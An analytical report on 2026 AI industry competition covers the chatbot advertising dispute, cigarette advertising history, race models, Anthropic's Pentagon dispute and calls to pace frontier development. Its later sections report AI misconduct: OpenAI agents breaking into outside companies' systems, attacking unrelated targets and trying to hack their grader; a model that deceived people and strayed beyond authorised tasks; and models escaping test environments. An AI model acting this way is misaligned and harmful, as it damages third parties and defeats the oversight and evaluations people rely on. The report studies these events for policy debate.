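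Altman called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest". He also wrote that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, whereas OpenAI has to reach billions of people who can't pay for a subscription. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) quotes OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, as saying that the "real betrayal" is control, not ads.

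Altman had a point about the commercial's honesty, since it showed a sales pitch inside the advice and OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them separate from answers. *Claude is a space to think* makes Anthropic's case more fairly, using the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without advertisements would look for the cause, while one with them would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Even advertisements kept separate from answers would reward the company for keeping people in the chat longer, though the most useful conversation may be short. Anthropic also predicted that advertising would expand once revenue targets depended on it.

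OpenAI started its test on 9 February, the day after the game. Under the rules in its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), only adults on the free tier and the cheapest paid tier would see advertisements, and none would appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. OpenAI would choose advertisements using the current topic and past chats, but advertisers would not see conversations. Free users could turn advertisements off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

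OpenAI's advertising business then grew quickly. By the end of August it was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year and operating in more than 40 countries, according to the company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In February OpenAI had promised guardrails against narrow targeting, but by August it was offering advertisers custom audiences and tools for tracking what people did after seeing an advertisement. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI was testing advertisements that appear while ChatGPT prepares an answer. Anthropic's prediction that advertising would expand looks right so far. OpenAI still says that advertisements do not influence answers and that its measures of users' trust have not fallen, but it has not published those measures.

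Anthropic has so far kept advertisements out of Claude, though it reserved the right to change this policy if it explained why. The pledge costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, since Anthropic earns money from businesses and subscribers. Anthropic has also only partly answered Altman's question about people who can't pay. It offers a free version and discounts for nonprofits, but ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August.

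The campaign made many people think about advertising in chatbots, which has some value even if they learned little about OpenAI's plans. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the view of Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, that the commercial succeeded by addressing the main unspoken use of AI, as a kind of therapist. This is probably not the main use, since OpenAI's own study found that only about 2 per cent of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, but a hidden sales motive would matter most in those conversations.

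Academics found a privacy problem that the commercials did not mention. Wang (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, describes an experiment at the University of California, Davis, in which researchers typed "pregnancy test near me" into chatbots and recorded the data that left the browser. Fifteen chatbots shared links to conversations or chat identifiers with outside advertising, analytics or social media companies, and several exposed users' names or email addresses. Meta uses what people tell its AI tools to target advertisements on its social networks. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that Meta promised to exclude topics such as health and politics, but questions how the company will recognise them.

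### Cigarettes in the 1950s

Cigarette companies once frightened customers about cigarettes. In 1950 two studies showed a strong correlation between smoking and lung cancer. *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past*, a 1986 article by Calfee, describes how the companies responded. Calfee was an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates American advertising.

P. Lorillard, which had 6 per cent of the market, introduced Kent in 1952 with a filter that removed much of the tar. Its television commercials showed the dark stain that smoke left on the filter. Philip Morris claimed its brand "takes the fear out of smoking". All four smaller companies advertised this way, while the two largest, with 59 per cent of sales between them, never did. Cigarette sales per person had risen almost every year since 1931, but fell 3 per cent in 1953 and another 6 per cent in 1954.

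Calfee explains the split by size. Fear advertising makes some smokers quit and others switch to the advertised brand. Suppose a campaign makes 6 per cent of 1,000 smokers quit, evenly across brands. A company with 60 customers loses about 4 of them, and recovers if it wins over fewer than one in 200 of its rivals' remaining customers. A company with 300 customers loses 18 and has to win over nearly one in 35. In general, a company with market share *s* gains from a campaign that makes a fraction *d* of smokers quit only if the fraction of rivals' remaining customers it attracts exceeds

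*sd* / ((1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)).

Anthropic's position in February 2026 was like Lorillard's. ChatGPT had more than 800 million users and Claude had far fewer, so Anthropic had little to lose if its commercials made people warier of chatbots in general.

The same cigarette companies cooperated to deny the danger. In December 1953 the heads of most of them met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they ran full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers, and their new research committee was to insist that nobody had proved smoking causes disease. Smokers could therefore read both that one brand protected their lungs better than the others and that no danger had been proved.

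In autumn 1954 the FTC circulated draft rules against mentioning the throat, the lungs or doctors in cigarette advertisements. The rules left companies free to advertise taste and pleasure. Fear advertising stopped within months and sales recovered. Calfee blames the FTC for ending fear advertising, but Solow's *Exorcising the Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (2001) uses industry documents and the advertisements' content to argue that the companies colluded to end it. These accounts may be partly compatible, since a rule that stops every company from mentioning lungs also makes it easier for them to keep an agreement not to mention them.

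Competition returned in 1957, after *Consumer Reports* and *Reader's Digest* published measurements showing that many filter cigarettes had as much tar as unfiltered ones. Companies began to advertise low tar, and average tar and nicotine fell by nearly 40 per cent in under three years. The FTC negotiated a ban on such claims in 1960, and the decline almost stopped.

Calfee's story is a strong argument against some kinds of regulation, but it makes the competition look better than it was. Kent's tar rose sixfold between tests in 1952 and 1955, and its original filter contained asbestos. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* adds that people who switched to low-tar brands took deeper and more frequent puffs, so their exposure hardly changed. The advertisements helped spread news of a danger that scientists had found, but they were quite unreliable about how to avoid it.

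### When a harm gives a company something to sell

Advertising by rival brands spread news of the harm from cigarettes because scientists had already found it, brands could claim to differ, and the people at risk were the ones choosing what to buy. AI's slow harms meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Harm | Can one product claim to avoid it? | Does the person harmed choose the product? | What a competitor can advertise |
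|---|---|---|---|
| Tar in cigarettes | Yes, with a filter | Yes | Less tar |
| Advertisements in a chatbot | Yes, by carrying none | Usually | No advertisements |
| Emotional dependence | Partly | Yes, but may enjoy what causes it | Restraint, mainly to parents |
| Lost entry-level jobs | Hardly, if it does the work well | No, the employer does | Almost nothing |

Advertising is the only one of the three AI harms that led to a major campaign, and it was the easiest to remove from a product. Flattery is harder to remove because a company could promise a chatbot that disagrees with people more often, but customers who tried it might go back to one that praised them. Anthropic and OpenAI also knew in 2025 that both companies' models flattered users, so neither could safely attack the other over it.

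Better measurement might change this. Cigarette companies competed on tar after magazines published figures that smokers trusted. If an independent body regularly rated how much each chatbot flatters its users, or how its heavy users fare after a year, a developer with a good score would want to advertise it. The ratings would have to be based on long-term studies of real users, because the cigarette case suggests that a product can do well on a machine test without making anybody healthier.

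Ratings would do much less for people who lose work. Suppose a developer advertised that its model replaced fewer employees than its competitor's. An employer that wanted to cut costs would have a reason to buy from the competitor, and an employer that wanted to keep its staff could do so with either model. The people who lose their jobs, or never get one, are not the customers, so they can't put pressure on the developer by taking their business elsewhere. It would be even harder for a developer to advertise that its model avoids the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because that loss would come from the combined effect of all the models on sale.

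## What happens to a developer that holds back

Keeping advertisements out of Claude costs Anthropic little because it earns its money elsewhere. Delaying a powerful model or refusing a large customer can cost a developer far more, and a competitor may release a similar model or serve that customer instead. A company that objects to its industry's behaviour can correct others only if it can afford to object and someone with power hears the objection.

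### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. That team's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

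A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, µ is 2 and *e* is 1, and nobody knows how capable anyone is. If every team sets its safety at 0.8, each has a 20 per cent chance of finishing first and a 16 per cent chance of succeeding. If one team cuts its safety to 0.7, its chance of finishing first rises to 25 per cent and its chance of succeeding to 17.5 per cent. The others can work this out too, so they all keep cutting until they reach 0.4. They stop there because a team that cut further, to 0.3, would lower its chance of success from 8 to 7.5 per cent. The risk of disaster is now 60 per cent. Every team would have done better if all five had chosen complete safety, which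 would have given each a 20 per cent chance of success.

In general, a small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of finishing first by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance at

*s* = µ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if µ is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. Halving the enmity in the example would reduce the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

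Under the same assumptions, if four teams stay at a safety level of 0.4 and the fifth insists on complete safety, its chance of finishing first drops from 20 to about 3 per cent. The risk of disaster drops only from 60 to 58 per cent, because one of the other four nearly always wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information can make the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2 and *e* is 1:

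| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it. If everyone's capability is known, a leader that is Δ ahead of the second team sets its safety at Δ/*e*, so a leader that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger because the winner is unlikely to be a weak team.

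The model leaves out most of what might reward a company for being cautious. It has one finish line and one winner, so nobody learns from a small accident along the way. It also has no customers who prefer a safer product, no courts and no regulators. Later researchers have added some of this. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides the race into many steps. At each step, a team can skip its precautions to go faster, but the more often the winner has done so, the more likely a setback becomes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in such a race chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Players in a game risk much less than a company's directors do, but the result fits the idea that when one company rushes, it leads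 others to rush too.

The models conflict more seriously on secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams were safest when they knew nothing about capabilities. The results probably differ because those teams choose a safety level only once, whereas firms that watch each other over time can reward a rival's restraint by holding back too. The public has its own reason to prefer openness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the dangers harder to debate.

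### Promises that depend on competitors

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and the safeguards it requires. Under a new clause, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

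OpenAI's clause makes some sense, because if anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company protects fewer people by refusing. But a second source of help still adds risk, especially if it has a billion users, and OpenAI would itself judge how much. The requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the competitor limits the damage. If every developer adopted this clause, none could undercut another, but all of them could lower their safeguards towards the level of any company that had no such rule.

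Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had promised that the company would never train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Frontier Voices' *Competition* reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, and that its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that Anthropic replaced the pledge with a non-binding framework, which it said "can and will change".

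Kaplan's reason is close to the calculation a lone objector faces. If others would build the model anyway, a company that stops gives up its influence and makes the world only slightly safer. (He objected to acting alone, which leaves room for developers to slow down together.) But a promise that lapses when competitors move quickly is of little use in a race, when people need it most.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said the change put Anthropic into "triage mode". He warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows without any single moment setting off alarms. This seems to me the strongest criticism. A fixed threshold gives staff, journalists and officials a specific point at which to ask whether the company has kept its word. Without one, nobody has a particular reason to object to a new model that is only a little more dangerous than the last.

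Anthropic's founders had hoped for a "race to the top," in which a safety-minded company succeeds commercially and competitors copy its practices. Companies that copy one another could also copy a retreat from those practices. Dubach observes that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks resemble Anthropic's, though all three companies faced similar regulatory pressure and might have developed them independently. He thinks safety limits will most likely become a handicap for Anthropic while its competitors go on without them.

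### Two models held back

Anthropic still held back a model two months after dropping its pledge. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too capable at hacking for general release, and offered it to selected organisations so they could fix their software. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, places the announcement somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. People in the industry told him the tool was useful but not magical.

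Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model and committed resources to securing critical software at no charge to its national security customers. It has not said how much revenue it lost. But the benefits of holding back may have offset part of the cost. Anthropic gained a reputation for having a formidable model, and by 17 April senior White House officials were discussing collaboration with the company, which the president had banned from government in February.

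The delay gave defenders only a limited head start, since Zhipu's open-weight model could build cyberattacks at about the same level by September.

In early June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra guardrails. Within days the Trump administration imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the version for approved organisations, and Anthropic shut down access to both. Masnick reports that the trigger was a jailbreak and that Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also develops models, had told the government about it. If the report is right, another company's private warning got a model withdrawn much faster than any public quarrel between developers has. The episode also shows that a cautious release doesn't protect a developer from punishment for the faults that remain. Masnick adds that some venture capitalists who had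 accused the Biden administration of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering, so their objection to government control apparently depended on whose model it was. The withdrawal was temporary, and Anthropic was selling a later version by November.

OpenAI also held back a model in September. It abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

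The decision probably cost OpenAI several weeks of sales of an improved model, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. There is little sign that its competitors also slowed down, and Meta launched Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open that same October. But OpenAI could still sell its earlier models, and it had just spent the summer explaining why its agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Another such incident might have hurt it more than the delay did. Armstrong and colleagues left out this kind of incentive, because the teams they describe lose nothing by being reckless unless they win.

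In both cases the developer decided for itself, after running its own tests, and neither risked much by waiting. Neither decision is evidence of what a company would do if it were about to lose its place at the frontier.

### Anthropic's two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could direct deadly force without human control.

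The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law.

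The second argument depends on a gap in the law. American agencies buy location and browsing records from data brokers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it didn't think it needed a warrant. No agency has enough analysts to read such records for the whole country, but an AI system could read them and describe what each person does and believes. A promise to obey the law therefore protects people less than it used to. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites a New York Times report that the talks broke down over this point. Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under foreign intelligence law, but it wanted a binding promise that Claude wouldn't be used on commercial bulk data.

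On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable but that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. The judge later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

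Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. Formal designations under two laws followed on 3 March.

These steps increased the amount Anthropic stood to lose by objecting. The original agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 1 per cent of the roughly $10 billion a year that Dubach says Anthropic was earning by the end of 2025. The company could afford to lose that, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Under the full ban, Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with doubts about working with the company, and one partner switched to a competitor's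 model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the ban. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the main clause, which allows use for "all lawful purposes". The company claimed the same two red lines as Anthropic and added a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one, including Anthropic's.

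The claim had some basis. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and it could not see how the military used Claude. OpenAI would run its models on its own cloud service, keep control of the safety filters and have security-cleared staff involved. But Transformer found the contract's wording weak. The contract prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, and an agency might argue that records anyone can buy are not private. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman also pointed out that the published text didn't settle what would happen if OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful use.

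Three days after the deal, OpenAI and the department amended it to prohibit the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers, and to require a separate agreement before the NSA could use OpenAI's services. The amendment addressed the most specific criticism, on the point over which Anthropic's talks had failed. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for argument, and outsiders cannot check how the department applies them. But the amendment is probably the best example so far of a dispute between developers leading to better protection for people outside the industry. Journalists and a former OpenAI employee supplied much of the pressure, but they were able to compare the contract with Anthropic's position.

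The two chief executives were less constructive. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater" and that Sam Altman replied with a veiled remark about companies that abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. OpenAI nevertheless told the government that it opposed the designation, and asked the department to offer all developers the same terms and to settle with Anthropic.

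### Who supported the objector

Employees of Google and OpenAI wrote an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", to try to stop the government from playing their companies off against each other. They accused the department of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and argued that this works only if none of them know where the others stand. Their argument supports openness that lets competitors coordinate, which the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model could not do.

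Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on the open letter on the day of the deadline, while the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that almost 400 of the first 450 signatures came from Google. The total eventually reached nearly 900. More than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon.

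The letter did not achieve its aim. OpenAI signed its agreement the same day, and Altman later told his staff that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether a particular military strike was good, according to a CNBC transcript quoted by Techdirt. In April, ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that Google was close to a classified deal without the protections Anthropic had wanted. More than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse it. As with SB 1047, employees were more willing than their companies to take a competitor's side.

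Trade groups supported Anthropic for a different reason. They said their members feared that the government could do the same to them without any findings or process. They were defending a company's freedom to set terms for its customers, including the government, and did not have to agree with Anthropic about surveillance or weapons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from the trade groups TechNet, which had fought SB 1047, and the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed SB 53. Other supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union and a group of Catholic theologians.

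As Lindblom would have expected, companies that argue over audits and disclosure laws united when the government threatened corporate autonomy, which he counted among the grand issues. The dispute also shows a limit to his theory. Governments depend on business as a whole, so they have little reason to defer to a single firm when others will do the work.

### Conflicting rulings

Because Hegseth had used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The court in California suspended the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law at issue there covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence of this. Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and the department was still negotiating with the company a day after the formal designation.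 She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also said the department could still choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, voting two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions. The second law covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the military cannot use an old version forever. The majority accepted that Anthropic's campaign for AI regulation was protected speech but held that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term.

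Differences between the two laws explain much of the conflict, and the appeals court said it did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of the law she applied. But the courts also disagreed about why the government acted, which differences in wording cannot explain. Judge Lin's account fits the record better, because Anthropic had kept the same two limits for years while the department cleared it for secret work, and officials first raised the possibility of a designation after the argument became public.

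Thayer (2026) makes the best case for the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to forbid contractors to use Claude for their own unrelated work.

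The trade group CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, criticised the appeals ruling for leaving contractors less certain about what might count as a risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The designation under the second law remained in force at the start of December.

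### How competition weakened and amplified the objection

Hegseth could refuse Anthropic's terms because he had other suppliers. If Anthropic had been the only developer with a capable model, he would have had to bargain with it or compel it by law. Karen Henderson, the dissenting appeals judge, pointed out that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's likely replacement would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. The next company to notice a danger has now seen that objecting can lead to designation.

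Anthropic was hardest to replace where it was furthest ahead. In April, while its lawyers were fighting the ban, the government was discussing the use of Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it, according to news reports. Anthropic's position resembles that of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which can take more precautions the larger its lead. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that cautious developers will slow the race, because a company has to keep racing if it wants to be able to object.

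Competition also helped to make the objection public. OpenAI had to explain why it had accepted a deal that Anthropic had refused, so it published part of its contract and defended it clause by clause. If a single supplier had negotiated in private, outsiders would have had no second set of terms to compare. Competition was not the only cause, since leaks to newspapers revealed why the talks had broken down, and Amodei had a commercial interest in looking principled. But few people knew before the dispute that the government wanted to be free to use AI on records about Americans that it could buy without a warrant.

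Neither the people in those records nor anyone who might face an autonomous weapon had a part in the negotiations. Amodei accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, and he is right that a supplier's terms of service are a poor substitute for law. A contract protects people only while the department uses that supplier. Congress could forbid agencies to buy such records at all, whichever company's model processes them.

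## The 2026 call to slow down and the request for an antitrust exemption

In September 2026 the heads of four competing developers publicly agreed that the industry should improve its models more slowly than it could, which they called pacing. Campaigners had wanted a complete pause since 2023, but under pacing the companies would keep training and releasing models. In arguing about the speed of development, the industry has come about as close as it ever has to one of Lindblom's grand issues, which he expected business to avoid debating openly. The proposal also raised a legal problem, because American competition law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to produce less.

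### From testing models to slowing them down

The plan Amodei published in June was more conventional. It was modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. A government agency, or private organisations it authorised and inspected, would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Amodei thought governments might later need harsher rules if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he did not want to write them yet. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance.

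That same month the Anthropic Institute, a research group within the company, wrote that Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In July Demis Hassabis proposed his self-regulatory body for the industry.

Sam Altman also had reason to reconsider after OpenAI's agents broke into two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against new abilities.

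On 28 July employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", with support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode. Allwork.Space (2026) counted more than 1,100 signatures, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the ability to slow down later and did not ask for a slower pace now.

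Amodei signed the statement, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta. The AI Daily Brief notes that people signed as individuals, whereas companies had signed the letter on open weights a few days before. Song could therefore support pacing even though Mark Zuckerberg opposed any delay. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, went further than the statement, comparing a sudden acceleration of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and writing that developers had to coordinate to survive it.

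On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon revealed no new incident, and both companies had already disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments. But his former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

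Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" four days later, at 10 a.m. on Saturday, 12 September. Berkowitz (2026) gives the times in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" at about eleven, and Altman agreed at half past twelve. Hassabis responded at seven in the evening and was the most guarded, saying the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

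Musk's support surprised people because he had stayed out of the recent calls for a slowdown. But in 2023 he had signed a letter asking every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. No developer did, and Musk announced his own AI company a few months later. His record is a reason to give little weight to an endorsement that doesn't commit the endorser to anything specific.

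### What Amodei asked for

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he likens studying the models of that time to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these faults directly. He believes that spending an extra year or two on making models do what their developers intend could greatly reduce the danger.

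Two developments convinced Amodei that slowing down had become urgent. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had become much faster since roughly the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which he took as a warning to the whole industry. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, some sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and had tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The attack did little economic damage, so his forecast depends heavily on his judgement of how quickly such agents are improving.

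He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China.

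Amodei acknowledged that under the second step, Chinese developers would overtake American ones if the Americans slowed down by more than their lead. American government testers had estimated that lead at about eight months. If that estimate is right, coordination among democracies could not safely provide the year or two that Amodei hopes for, so his plan depends on China's cooperation more than the order of its steps suggests.

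In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier. Amodei repeated that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable. The proposal would therefore address only one part of the grand issue, how fast to build AI, and not whether to build it.

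### Evaluators inside the companies

An ordinary evaluator tests a finished model for a few weeks and sees what the developer chooses to show. Under the new arrangement, evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). They could watch how a company trains a model, check whether staff follow the safety rules, and report incidents. Amodei borrowed the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

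The arrangement matters for pacing because outsiders cannot otherwise tell whether a company has slowed down. Altman wrote that progress would remain rapid "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be". Only someone who knows how fast the company could have moved can check a promise like that. A three-month gap between releases might reflect caution or a failed training run.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can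 redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These are real concessions. METR now works inside both companies and may notice if one skips a check that the other considers essential. OpenAI noticed something similar when it tested Claude in 2025. But the companies chose their evaluators, whereas a bank supervisor has legal powers and does not need the bank's invitation to return next year. The companies also keep some control over what the public reads. A redaction clause that sounds narrow could cover the most useful finding, since a developer may regard the details of a dangerous ability as a trade secret.

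OpenAI copied the idea quickly, which supports Amodei's theory of a race to the top. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) quotes Altman as promising within hours to "do the same", and OpenAI announced its agreements a month after Anthropic's. As an example of how such pressure works, Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies usually then take an interest in the practice. He adds that the effect is stronger when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Nobody outside the companies can check the story about recruits, but it plausibly explains how safety practices could spread without a law.

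### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, one cautious team barely reduces the danger, so an effective slowdown has to include its competitors, and agreements between competitors are subject to antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason, but they condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically (per se). Agreements to limit output are the standard example, so if two steelmakers each agreed to close a furnace, a court would not accept cleaner air as a defense.

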